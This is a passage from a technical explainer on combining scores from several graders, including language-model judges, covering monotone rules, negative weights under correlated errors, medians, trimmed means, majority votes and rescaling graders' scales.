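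Occasional random scores can have the same effect. Suppose quality is either 4 or 5 on a ten-point scale. Four times out of five, the grader gives the correct grade (half the time) or a grade one point above or below it (a quarter each). Otherwise the grader picks any of the ten grades at random. A 6 is 11 times as likely when the quality is 5 as when it is 4 (0.22 against 0.02). A 10 can only be a random score, so it is equally likely for either quality. Discarding scores far from the median is therefore a rough version of the best rule for such graders, even though it can let a higher score lower the result.

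The condition always holds for graders whose errors follow a normal distribution. If quality is either a or a higher value b, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the log of the likelihood ratio is (b − a)(x − (a + b)/2)/σ², which rises linearly with the score x. When quality has many levels, the ratio must rise with x for every pair of them, and then the expected quality never falls when a score rises.

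An evaluator with labelled outputs can estimate the ratios by counting, but the counts need to be large. If 100 good and 100 bad outputs matched the table exactly, the ratio for a 2 would be twice the ratio for a 3. The logarithm of that factor is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.42, so the reversal could easily be chance. With 200 of each, the standard error would be 0.30 and the evidence fairly convincing. Without that much evidence, merging the two grades is safer. "2 or 3" then has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, against 0.2 for a 1, which makes the rule monotone again but loses any information in the distinction between 2 and 3. Adding a grader who checks facts would address the cause of the reversal.

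### Good graders with shared errors

So far we have assumed that the graders' errors are independent of one another. If the errors are dependent, a non-monotone rule can be best even when every grader is accurate and satisfies the likelihood-ratio condition on its own.

Suppose two graders' scores equal the true quality plus an error, and the errors average zero. Their standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, with σ₁ the smaller, and their correlation is ρ. If the second grader has weight w and the first has 1 − w, the combined score is also right on average, and its variance is

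(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight for the second grader:

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two scores, so it is positive. The less precise grader's weight is therefore negative exactly when the correlation ρ exceeds σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Two equally precise graders never meet this condition, however high their correlation. Bates and Granger derived the formula in 1969 for combining economic forecasts, where the actual outcome corresponds to true quality.

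Suppose two graders have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, which is well above the ratio of their standard deviations, 0.5. The weights that minimize the variance are 4/3 for the first grader and −1/3 for the second, and the variance is 0.8. If the evaluator requires non-negative weights, the best choice is to ignore the second grader, which gives a variance of 1. The plain average does much worse, with a variance of 2.05.

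The second grader's weight is negative because, with these figures, its error is on average 1.6 times the first grader's, plus some independent noise. When the second grader scores an output higher than the first does, most likely both have scored it too high, the second by more. The best estimate is therefore the first grader's score minus a third of the gap between the two scores. If the graders give 6 and 8, the estimate is 5.33. If the second grader gives 9 instead of 8, the estimate drops to 5.

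In both cases the result is lower than either score. A monotone rule that returns unanimous scores unchanged can't do this, because its result always lies within the panel's range. In *Too similar to combine?*, the most thorough study of negative weights, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) regard the ability to leave that range as the main advantage of negative weights. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, they found that the actual outcome lay outside the range of all the forecasts in 37% to 83% of periods, depending on what was being forecast and how far ahead. Negative weights are for shared errors that vary from one output to the next. If a panel were too generous by the same amount on every output, subtracting a constant would correct it without breaking monotonicity.

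Pass/fail votes can behave the same way. Balasubramanian and colleagues model dependence by giving each pair of graders a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to pass the same outputs. In one of their constructed examples, the second of three graders passes 38% of the outputs in the positive class and only 3% of the others, so this grader is clearly better than chance. Yet whatever the other two vote, a pass from the second grader divides the odds of the positive class by about eight. The second grader beats chance only because its passes tend to coincide with fails from the other two, and on this panel those fails are strong evidence for the positive class.

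That example is easy to dismiss because its other two graders are worse than chance. A theorem in the same work covers large panels in which every grader is better than chance. For example, suppose that about 30 graders on a panel of 100 pass a typical bad output. About 90 pass a good output four times in five, but one time in five nearly all the graders share a misunderstanding and only about 10 pass it. Each grader passes 74% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, yet a total of 10 or 90 passes indicates a good output and a total of 30 indicates a bad one. The near-perfect rule accepts an output when the vote is lopsided in either direction, and it would switch from accepting to rejecting if 20 graders changed from fail to pass, raising the total from 10 to 30. A rule that treats the votes as independent rejects the misunderstood fifth of good outputs, however large the panel is.

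Real panels of language models seem to have much weaker couplings than the three-grader example, where they reach 4.8 in magnitude. When Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted their model to ten models grading relevance, toxicity and summaries, the strongest coupling on any task was 0.69, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Allowing for couplings still improved accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points over a weighted vote that assumes independence. That version of the model used the same couplings for both classes, so the best rule is still a weighted vote, which is monotone if all the weights are positive. Letting the couplings differ between classes, which can require rules like the lopsided one, raised accuracy by about one point on two tasks and lowered it by half a point on the third. The large gain came from correcting the weights for dependence, and a monotone rule may capture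 most of it.

### When to rule out negative weights

The weights of 4/3 and −1/3 are best only if the evaluator knows the correlation, ρ. Suppose it was 0.8 on the labelled outputs but is lower on new ones. The variance of the combined score under these weights is 2.22 − 1.78ρ. Using the first grader alone gives a variance of 1, so the combined score has a higher variance once the correlation drops below 0.69. At a correlation of 0.4, its variance is 1.51, about 50% higher. Dependence between language models does vary by about this much between tasks. In the study by Balasubramanian and colleagues, the average coupling between the two DeepSeek models was 0.57 for toxicity and 0.10 for summaries.

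Even on a single task, the evaluator has to estimate the weights, and the cost of doing so grows with the panel. If the errors are normal, estimating the weights of n unbiased graders from T labelled outputs multiplies the lowest achievable variance, on average, by

1 + (n − 1)/(T − n).

For the two graders above, 0.8 times this factor falls below 1 once there are seven labelled outputs. A panel of nine graders with the same possible gain from negative weights would need 42 labelled outputs, or 162 if the possible gain were only 5%. These figures slightly favour the constraint because they assume that the evaluator already knows the best non-negative weights.

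Forecasters have far more experience with this problem than evaluators of AI systems. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues try to explain why combining forecasts with estimated "optimal" weights often works poorly in practice. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of work, attributes the large errors in these weights to the difficulty of estimating how forecasters' errors vary together, especially when there are many forecasts.

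Radchenko and colleagues measured the effect by combining forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment, one and two years ahead, from the European Central Bank's survey. They compared the squared errors with those of the plain average over 16 quarters. Without a constraint, the estimated weights did worse than the plain average in five of the six cases, and in one of them the squared error was almost nine times as large. Some weights were as low as −30. When the researchers required non-negative weights during estimation, the error was 2% to 31% lower than the plain average's in all six cases, though two of the differences were not statistically significant at the 10% level.

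Lowering the limit on the weights from zero to −0.5 improved the combination in four of the six cases, but for inflation its squared error was 1.6 and 2.0 times that of the plain average. In the researchers' simulations with only two forecasts and 30 observations, setting negative estimates to zero did more harm than leaving them alone in most of the settings where the best weight was negative. These results are consistent because estimating weights for the survey's dozens of forecasters from fewer than 60 quarters is close to the worst case, while estimating them for two forecasts from 30 observations is easy.

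Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that requiring non-negative weights gives the same result as lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances and then applying no constraint. In the example with two graders, the constraint has the same effect as treating the correlation as 0.6 instead of 0.8 and the second grader's variance as 2.8 instead of 4. This moves the estimate in the right direction if the high correlation was partly an accident of a small sample, but it discards useful information if the correlation was real.

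Non-negative weights are a sensible default for most panels, though they are not always optimal. A negative weight may be justified if the panel is small, there are at least a few hundred labelled outputs from the same task, and the evaluator can confirm on fresh outputs that the weight reduces the error. Even then, the reduction has to outweigh the awkward incentive it creates, because developers could raise a system's combined score by making its outputs less appealing to the grader with the negative weight.

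### Three meanings of "non-adversarial"

Writers on combining votes often assume that graders are not adversarial, but they mean different things by it. The weakest meaning is that a grader is better than chance, so good outputs pass more often than bad ones or score higher on average. This is enough to justify a monotone rule for pass/fail votes with independent errors, but not for graded scores, as the example of the grader with three grades showed.

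Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, contrast two versions of the assumption that workers do better than chance. Some earlier work assumed only that the workers' average accuracy is above one half, which allows for individuals whose votes should count in reverse. Shah and colleagues assume that every worker has at least an even chance of being right on every question, citing evidence that crowdsourcing workers at worst answer at random. That evidence concerns people doing paid labelling tasks. A language model that reliably mistakes fluent nonsense for good work would break the assumption, because it has no chance of being right on those outputs, even if it is right on most others.

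An evaluator with no reference labels has to make some assumption of this kind, because the votes alone don't show whether the panel is usually right or usually wrong. Shah and colleagues point out that if we swapped all the correct answers and replaced every accuracy p with 1 − p, the pattern of votes would look exactly the same.

A stronger meaning is that the likelihood ratio rises with the grade, so a higher score is never evidence of lower quality. With only two grades, this is the same as being better than chance. When graders share errors, the condition has to hold given the other graders' scores, because a score that favors an output on its own can count against it once the other scores are known. This is the meaning that justifies a monotone rule, and the best one for "non-adversarial" when nothing more is specified.

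The strongest meaning also requires honest reporting, which means the grader gives the same score whatever rule the evaluator uses and whatever the other graders are likely to say. Honesty leads to a rising likelihood ratio only if the grader's judgement is sound. If a grader correctly reports that an output has probability x of being good, the likelihood ratio of the report is x/(1 − x) multiplied by (1 − π)/π, which rises with x. An honest grader who is fooled by fluent nonsense can still fail the condition. A grader who gives a 5 to every output they like and a 1 to the rest, to have more influence on the average, is not reporting honestly, but a 5 from that grader is still better evidence than a 1. A monotone rule remains appropriate for a panel with such a grader, although the mean may give that grader too much influence. Honest reporting becomes a separate concern when graders know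 the rule and have a stake in the result.

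## Choosing between the mean, the median and other fixed rules

Without labelled outputs, an evaluator cannot estimate weights and must pick a fixed rule in advance. The mean, the median, the trimmed mean, the majority vote, the minimum and the maximum differ mainly in which kinds of grading errors they handle well.

The mean is the value with the smallest total squared distance from the panel's scores, and the median is the value with the smallest total distance. Squaring gives distant scores more influence. Suppose three graders give 2, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale. If the third grader changes the 5 to a 10, the mean rises from 3.67 to 5.33 but the median stays at 4. The median is the right choice if graders who give such scores are usually mistaken, but it loses useful information if they have noticed something the others missed.

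### Precision on graded scores

Suppose the graders' errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance. The mean of n scores then has 1/n of one grader's variance. If the errors are also normally distributed, no other rule that is right on average has a lower variance. With such errors, the median of three scores has 0.45 of one grader's variance, while the mean has 0.33. For five scores, the figures are 0.29 and 0.20, so the median of five is only a little more precise than the mean of three. On large panels, the median needs about 57% more graders than the mean for the same precision.

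The trimmed mean lies between the mean and the median. Dropping the highest and lowest of five scores and averaging the other three gives a variance of 0.23. TruLens recommends this rule for resisting outliers with less bias than the median, but when errors are symmetric, neither rule is biased, and its advantage over the median is lower variance.

The ranking of the rules changes if large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, or if graders err in only one direction. For five graders, the variances in units of one grader's variance are:

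| Rule | Normal errors | Double exponential errors | Upward errors only (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean (middle three) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Median | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Maximum | 0.45 | 0.74 | 1.46 |

The double exponential distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal. For this distribution, the median is better than the mean, and the trimmed mean is better than both. The last column describes graders who never invent a fault but sometimes overlook one, so every error raises the score. The lowest score is then the closest to the truth, and its variance is a fifth of the mean's. If errors only lowered the score, the highest score would have the same advantage.

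The trimmed mean is a good default for five or more graders on an interval scale when the evaluator knows little about their errors. It has 14% more variance than the mean in the first column and 19% less in the second.

These figures assume independent errors, and the choice of rule can do little to correct errors that graders share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten language models has an effective size of about 3.5. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models repeated at least 82 of 84 confident errors made by a specialised decision model.

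Scales with a top grade can also make errors lopsided. Suppose an answer deserves a 5, and each grader gives it a 5 with probability 0.7 and a 3 otherwise. The expected mean is 4.4 however many graders there are. The median of three grades is 5 in 78% of cases, and the median of nine is 5 in 90%. But if each grader gave the 5 only 40% of the time, the median would usually be 3, and adding more graders would make that more likely. The median therefore relies on most graders usually giving the right grade, and the mean on their errors cancelling out.

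### Majority votes

If three independent graders are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When each grader is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three graders, 94.2% with five, 96.7% with seven and 98.0% with nine. When each is right only 40% of the time, adding graders makes the majority less accurate, at 35.2% with three and 31.7% with five. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which Kohli identifies as the intuition behind large panels of models. Shared errors reduce the benefit of adding graders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a beta-binomial model of such errors that predicted the accuracy of homogeneous juries to within 0.02. Under that model, an error correlation of 0.2 lowers the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 85.1% for three graders who are each right 80% of the time.

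Adding a fourth grader leaves the accuracy at exactly 89.6% if a coin toss settles two-two ties. If a tie counts as a fail, 81.9% of good outputs pass and 97.3% of bad ones fail. TruLens settles a tie by taking the median of the underlying scores, so with a threshold of 0.5, four graders who give 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 get a combined score of 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

The third vote on a panel of three matters only when the first two differ. An evaluator can get the same results by asking two graders first and calling on the third only when they disagree. If the graders are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the first two disagree on 32% of outputs, so each output needs an average of 2.32 grades instead of 3. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It left out each model in turn and found that each model's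 vote decided a meaningful fraction of cases.

Turning grades into votes before combining them discards information. Suppose the graders' errors are independent and normal, and an output's quality is one standard deviation of those errors above the pass mark. Each grader passes it 84.1% of the time, and a majority of three passes it 93.2% of the time. The mean of the three scores is above the pass mark 95.8% of the time. The median has no such advantage over voting, because it is above the pass mark exactly when a majority of the scores are.

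### When a few graders can fail an output

Some evaluations fail an output if any grader fails it, which is the same as taking the minimum of their votes. Suppose each grader independently fails 10% of good outputs and passes 20% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good outputs failed | Bad outputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10% | 20% |
| Any of three can fail it | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
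| All three must fail it | 0.1% | 48.8% |
| Any two of five can fail it | 8.1% | 0.7% |

Whether the any-fail rule is worth its false alarms depends on how common bad outputs are. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad, the rule catches about five more of them than a majority vote does, but wrongly fails about 231 more good ones. It makes sense here only if passing a bad output does at least 48 times as much harm as failing a good one. Only 16% of the outputs it fails are bad, compared with 63% under the majority vote, so people who review the failures may stop taking them seriously.

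If an output fails when at least two of five graders fail it, the evaluator misses slightly fewer bad outputs than with the any-fail rule for three graders, and has less than a third of the false alarms. Both rules would miss many more bad outputs if the graders shared blind spots. For example, if 10% of bad outputs fool every grader and other errors bring each grader's miss rate up to 20%, the any-fail rule for three passes 10.1% of bad outputs instead of 0.8%. It still fails 27.1% of good outputs if false alarms remain independent.

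If any k graders can fail an item, the rule for graded scores is to compare the k-th lowest score with the pass mark. For a given k, that score tends to fall as the panel grows. With normal errors, the minimum of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true quality, and the minimum of five is 1.16 below it. Adding graders without lowering the pass mark therefore makes the test harder. When graders score the severity of harm instead of quality, the cautious rule uses the maximum instead of the minimum.

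Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested these rules on 14 language models. The models judged whether feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students was valid, and people labelled the feedback that six of the models had written. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With a majority vote, the panel of 14 rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

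If each of the 14 models had independently caught 25% of the invalid items, the four-vote rule would have rejected 48% of them and the majority vote 4%. The measured rates are much closer together, most likely because the models tended to catch the same items. Lowering the threshold does little to catch faults that hardly any grader notices.

The main measure in that study was the error in estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error was 4.8 percentage points for the majority vote and 2.8 for the four-vote rule. At first, 9.7% of the grades were missing, and these figures come from the repaired data. Before the repairs, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, because it counted a missing grade as a vote against the feedback. The four-vote rule's error barely changed, because the rule counts only explicit rejections. Jain and colleagues used human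 labels to choose the threshold of four, so an evaluator without labels should not expect to guess the best threshold.

A rule can also estimate the overall share well while misjudging many individual items. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The four-vote rule wrongly accepted 5.2% of all items and wrongly rejected another 4.2%. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but only about 36% of the rejected items were invalid.

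### Familiar steps that break monotonicity

The mode, or most frequent score, extends majority voting to more than two grades, but it is not monotone. If five graders give 5, 5, 1, 2 and 3, raising the 1 and the 2 to 3 lowers the mode from 5 to 3.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in language models' answers, uses a rule with the same flaw. Eight models each choose between two responses, A and B, or call a tie. The most common verdict wins, and if two verdicts share first place, the result is a tie. Suppose four models prefer A, two call a tie and two prefer B, so the result is A. If the two that preferred B call a tie instead, the result changes to a tie, even though their verdicts have moved towards A.

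Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how well the mode and some alternatives agree with people. They worded each grading prompt in five ways, combined the five resulting grades and calculated the correlation with human scores on three datasets:

| Rule | UPHELD | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
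| Grade given by more than half, other items discarded | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Grade given by more than half, otherwise the mean | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The third rule has the highest correlations, and Subasic and colleagues recommend it. But it gives no score to items without a majority, and only 58.7% of cases across their non-binary tasks had a majority. The remaining items are probably easier to grade, so its correlations are not comparable with the others. Among the rules that score every item, the mean beat the mode on all three datasets and the hybrid in the last row on two. The hybrid isn't monotone either. The grades 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 give a score of 4, but raising one of the 4s to a 5 removes the majority, so the score falls to the mean, 3.

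Discarding scores far from the median can also lower the result when a grader raises a score. With a limit of 1.5 points from the median, the scores 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 average 3.00, but if the 4 becomes a 5, the rule drops it and the other four average 2.75. Averaging the two closest of three scores has the same fault. The scores 1, 4 and 6 give 5, but raising the 1 to a 3 makes 3 and 4 the closest pair, and the result falls to 3.5.

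Trimming by rank avoids the problem. If the rule always drops the highest and lowest of five scores, both versions of the example give 3.00. Raising a score never reduces the number of scores at or above any given level, so no order statistic can fall. The trimmed mean is an average of order statistics, so it can't fall either. It always drops the same number of scores, whereas under the distance filter, whether a grader's score counts depends on the score itself.

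An evaluator who wants to limit how far scores can be from the median can move distant scores to the limit instead of dropping them. In the example, the 5 would count as 4.5, and the result would be 3.10. This rule is monotone because raising a score never lowers the median, the limits around it or the adjusted scores.

### Using one model's whole distribution over grades

Before a language model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible one. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can summarise them with the same rules, much as if the model had graded the output many times. For example, if the model gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to the grades 3, 4 and 5, the mode is 3, the median is 4 and the mean is 3.85. Evaluators usually record the most probable grade, which is the mode.

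*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean with the mode on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two sets of response pairs for which people had labelled the better response. The graders were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The cases combine four models, three ways of asking for a judgement, grading with or without written reasoning, and five groups of response pairs, so they overlap too much to count as 120 independent tests.

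Most of the mean's gain over the mode came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored each RewardBench response separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, the mode was 84.0% accurate and the mean 88.0%. The modes of the two responses tied in 17% of pairs, and a tie earns half a point. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, which accounts for nearly all of its advantage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the modes tied in 35% of pairs, and using the mean raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. A finer scale also helps the median by reducing ties. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's medians tied in 9% of pairs instead of 17%, and Llama's in 11% instead of 29%.

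In 30 of the 40 cases where models gave scores, the mean was more accurate when they were not asked to explain their reasoning first. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on separately scored RewardBench responses was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. Wang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning commits a model to one line of argument, so that it then puts most of the probability on one grade. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little, from 88.0% without reasoning to 87.4% with it, and on MT-Bench reasoning raised its accuracy. The smaller models did better with reasoning when they had to name the better response directly. None of the four models was a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to graders that always reason first.

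They also tested cautious summaries. One takes the first percentile, the lowest grade with a cumulative probability of at least 1%. It was more accurate than the median for Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench (79.2% against 73.9%), but slightly less accurate for GPT-4o on RewardBench (84.3% against 84.6%). Another takes the mean minus the lower semi-deviation, which measures spread like a standard deviation but counts only shortfalls below the mean. Subtracting it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

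An evaluator who wants a monotone rule can subtract the semi-deviation from the mean, but not the standard deviation. If a panel's scores change from 3, 3 and 3 to 3, 3 and 5, the mean minus the standard deviation drops from 3 to 2.72, while the mean minus the semi-deviation rises from 3 to 3.12. When higher scores raise the mean by d, no score's shortfall below the mean can grow by more than d, so the semi-deviation grows by at most d and the combined score cannot fall.

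When several models grade an output, the evaluator can pool their distributions before reducing them to a number, as *JudgeMoE* (2026) does. With equal weights, pooling doesn't change the mean, but it can change the median. Suppose two graders each give 51% to a 3 and 49% to a 5, and a third gives 100% to a 5. Their medians are 3, 3 and 5, so the median of the medians is 3. The pooled distribution gives 66% to a 5, so its median is 5.

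Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested whether the mean makes a model's judgements more consistent. They had models score responses separately and compare them directly, and counted a conflict whenever the two methods did not give the same order. With Llama-3.1-70B as the grader, single grades on a five-point scale conflicted with the direct comparison in 23.3% of pairs. Asking for grades out of 100 and taking the mean of the distribution reduced this to 14.9%. The same change reduced conflicts from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o, and from 58.8% to 49.3% for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had far more conflicts than the other two with either method.

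Part of this improvement follows from how a conflict is defined, because two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and means rarely tie. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. On the five-point scale, the new method's score was closer to the reference score than the single grade was in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. The mean of the distribution is useful for separating outputs that would otherwise tie, but it may not bring each score much closer to the truth. Taking the mean also requires an interval scale.

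### Breaking ties between medians

If the grades are only ordinal, the evaluator can break ties between medians with majority judgment, a voting method devised by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. It compares two outputs by their median grades. If these are equal, it removes one copy of the median grade from each output and compares the new medians, repeating this until the medians differ. When the number of remaining grades is even, it uses the lower median.

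Suppose five graders give output A the grades 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and output B the grades 1, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Both medians are 4. Removing one 4 from each to break the tie leaves 3, 3, 5 and 5 for A and 1, 4, 4 and 5 for B. The lower median is now 3 for A and 4 for B, so B ranks first. Four graders gave B at least a 4, compared with three for A. The mean favours A, 4.0 to 3.6, because it takes into account how far B's 1 falls below the other grades.

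For three graders, the procedure compares the middle grades, then the lowest, then the highest. For five graders, the order is third lowest, second lowest, fourth lowest, lowest, highest. Every step compares order statistics, so the ranking is monotone and does not depend on the spacing of the grades. Two outputs remain tied only if they received exactly the same set of grades. Majority judgment produces only a ranking, so an evaluator who needs a number still has to report the median.

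Under this method, as under the plain median, adding graders who prefer the leading output can make it lose. Suppose three graders give A the grades 2, 4 and 5 and B the grades 3, 3 and 5, so A leads by a median of 4 to 3. Two more graders join, and each gives A a 2 and B a 1. Both prefer A, but A's median is now 2 and B's is still 3, so B takes the lead. Monotonicity does not rule this out, because it concerns a fixed panel whose members change their scores. This cannot happen with the mean when the same graders score both outputs, since a grader who scores A higher than B always adds more to A's total. An evaluator who uses medians should therefore fix the size of the panel before seeing any scores.

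## Putting graders on a common scale

The fixed rules treat one grader's 4 as equal to another's. If the graders use the scale differently, an evaluator can convert each grader's scores to a common scale before applying the rule.

A simple model gives each grader i an unknown function fᵢ, so that an output of quality q receives the score fᵢ(q). The function can have any shape as long as it is strictly increasing, so a better output always gets a higher score. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) applies this model to settings such as peer review. If one reviewer scores every paper between 0.6 and 1 and another scores every paper between 0 and 0.4, adding a constant could correct the difference. But one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might also correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9. A straight line through both pairs would convert the first reviewer's 0.4 to 1.7, which is off the scale,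 so the conversion has to be curved.

A strictly increasing distortion destroys no information, because anyone who knew fᵢ could reverse it. Similarly, Li (2026) proves in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that distorting noisy scores in this way does not change the lowest error that calibration can reach. A harsh grader can therefore be as useful as an accurate one. Coarse grades, however, do lose information. If a grader gives a 1 to both bad and mediocre outputs, no conversion can separate them.

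How much harm miscalibration does depends on the rule for combining scores. If every grader scores every output, a grader who is lenient by a constant amount raises all the means equally. This leaves the ranking by mean unchanged, but it can move outputs past a pass mark and can change the ranking by median or minimum. Differences in spread do affect the ranking by mean. If one grader uses scores from 1 to 9 and another stays between 5 and 6, the first largely determines that ranking.

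### Ranks and standardised scores

Replacing each grader's scores with ranks removes every increasing distortion fᵢ, since fᵢ never changes the order of the outputs. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, and they carry no information when each grader scores only one output.

To standardise a grader's scores, the evaluator subtracts the grader's mean from each score and divides the result by the grader's standard deviation. This preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. It works if each grader's distortion is linear and the graders have scored the same outputs. If they have scored different outputs, standardising can erase real differences. Suppose one grader correctly scores three outputs 2, 3 and 4, and another correctly scores three others 6, 7 and 8. Both sets become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the output that scored 4 ties with the one that scored 8.

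Assigning outputs to graders at random makes the batches equal in quality on average, but small batches still differ by chance. Suppose the graders' severities have standard deviation s, the outputs' qualities have standard deviation d, and each grader scores n outputs. Ignoring random grading errors, uncorrected scores have an error with variance s². Subtracting each grader's mean removes that error but adds another with variance d²/n, because the mean also depends on the quality of the batch. The correction therefore helps only if s is larger than d/√n. With six outputs per grader, the standard deviation of severity would have to be at least 41% of that of quality. This may partly explain why John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, found normalising reviewers' scores "significantly harmful", in a remark that Wang and Shah quote.

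Standardising can also break monotonicity. In this example, two graders score three outputs, and the evaluator averages their standardised scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Grader 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Average standardised score | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| The same, if grader 1 gives A a 9 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.48 |

Output A leads output B until the first grader raises A's score from 3 to 9, which puts B ahead. The 9 increases the first grader's standard deviation from 0.8 to 3.6, so B's low score from that grader counts for less. The evaluator can prevent this by calculating each grader's mean and standard deviation once, on a fixed set of outputs, and using those values for every later output.

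### What scores add to rankings

Wang and Shah prove that scores can hold useful information beyond the ranking even when nothing is known about the distortions, contrary to what many researchers have held. They start with the smallest possible case, in which two graders each score one of two outputs, assigned by coin toss. Since each grader sees only one output, there are no rankings to use, and a method based on rankings can only guess and is right half the time.

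Choosing the output with the higher score is not always better than guessing. If qualities lie between 0 and 1 and the second grader adds 1 to every score, this method always chooses the output that grader scored, which is the better one only half the time. Any other fixed method must sometimes choose the output with the lower score. For any pair of scores where it does, there are distortions under which either grader would give the higher of the two scores to the better output and the lower to the worse one. The method is then wrong for at least one of the two results of the coin toss, so it does no better than guessing.

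The solution is to randomise the choice. If the scores differ by d, the evaluator chooses the higher-scored output with probability

(1 + w(d))/2,

where w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1, such as w(d) = d/(1 + d). A small gap leads to something close to a coin toss, and a large gap to a near-certain choice.

Suppose output A has quality 0.8, output B has quality 0.3, and the second grader adds 1 to each score it gives. If the second grader scores B, A gets 0.8 and B gets 1.3. B leads by 0.5, and the evaluator chooses A with probability 1/3. If the second grader scores A, A gets 1.8 and B gets 0.3. A leads by 1.5, and the evaluator chooses A with probability 0.8. On average, the evaluator chooses the better output 56.7% of the time.

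The same argument works for all increasing distortions. Write D₁ for A's lead when the first grader scores A, and D₂ for A's lead when the second grader does. Then

D₁ + D₂ = [f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + [f₂(A) − f₂(B)],

which is positive because A is better and both functions are increasing. If both leads are positive, the method favours A either way. If one is negative, the other must be larger in size, so the method favours A more strongly after one coin toss than it favours B after the other. The chance of choosing A is therefore always above one half.

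The advantage over guessing can be very small. If the second grader added 100 instead of 1, the chance of choosing A in the example would be 50.002%. In a simulation with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and one grader who adds 1, Wang and Shah found that the method made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, so it was still wrong about 45% of the time. When both graders were accurate, the randomised method was wrong about 38% of the time, although choosing the higher score would always be right.

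More graders help if the evaluator uses them in pairs. When half the graders score one output and half score the other, comparing means or medians can do no better than guessing, however many graders there are, because the result may depend only on which output was assigned the most generous graders. Wang and Shah match each grader of one output with a grader of the other, apply the randomised choice to each pair and take a majority vote. If each pair's choice were right 55% of the time, the majority vote of 101 pairs would be right about 84% of the time.

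Marichal and Mesiar showed that almost no rules keep comparisons the same under every stretching when each grader's scale can be stretched separately. The theorem does not contradict this result, because it allows the probability to change with the stretching and shows only that it stays above one half.

Few evaluators will want a method that can give a different answer each time it runs and sometimes prefers the lower-scored output. On most panels, every grader also scores every output, so the rankings already provide plenty of information. The method is more useful as a reason to assign graders at random when they cannot score everything. In the example, if the generous grader always scored B, the method would choose A only a third of the time.

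### Matching the distribution of reference labels

With reference labels for some outputs, the evaluator can estimate the conversion directly. Quantile matching converts a grade to the reference grade at the same position in the distribution:

g(x) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(x)),

where F_J(x) is the share of the grader's scores at or below x, and F_H⁻¹(p) is the lowest reference grade that at least a share p of the labels do not exceed. If a harsh grader gives 80% of outputs a 3 or less, and exactly 80% of the labels are 4 or less, a 3 becomes a 4.

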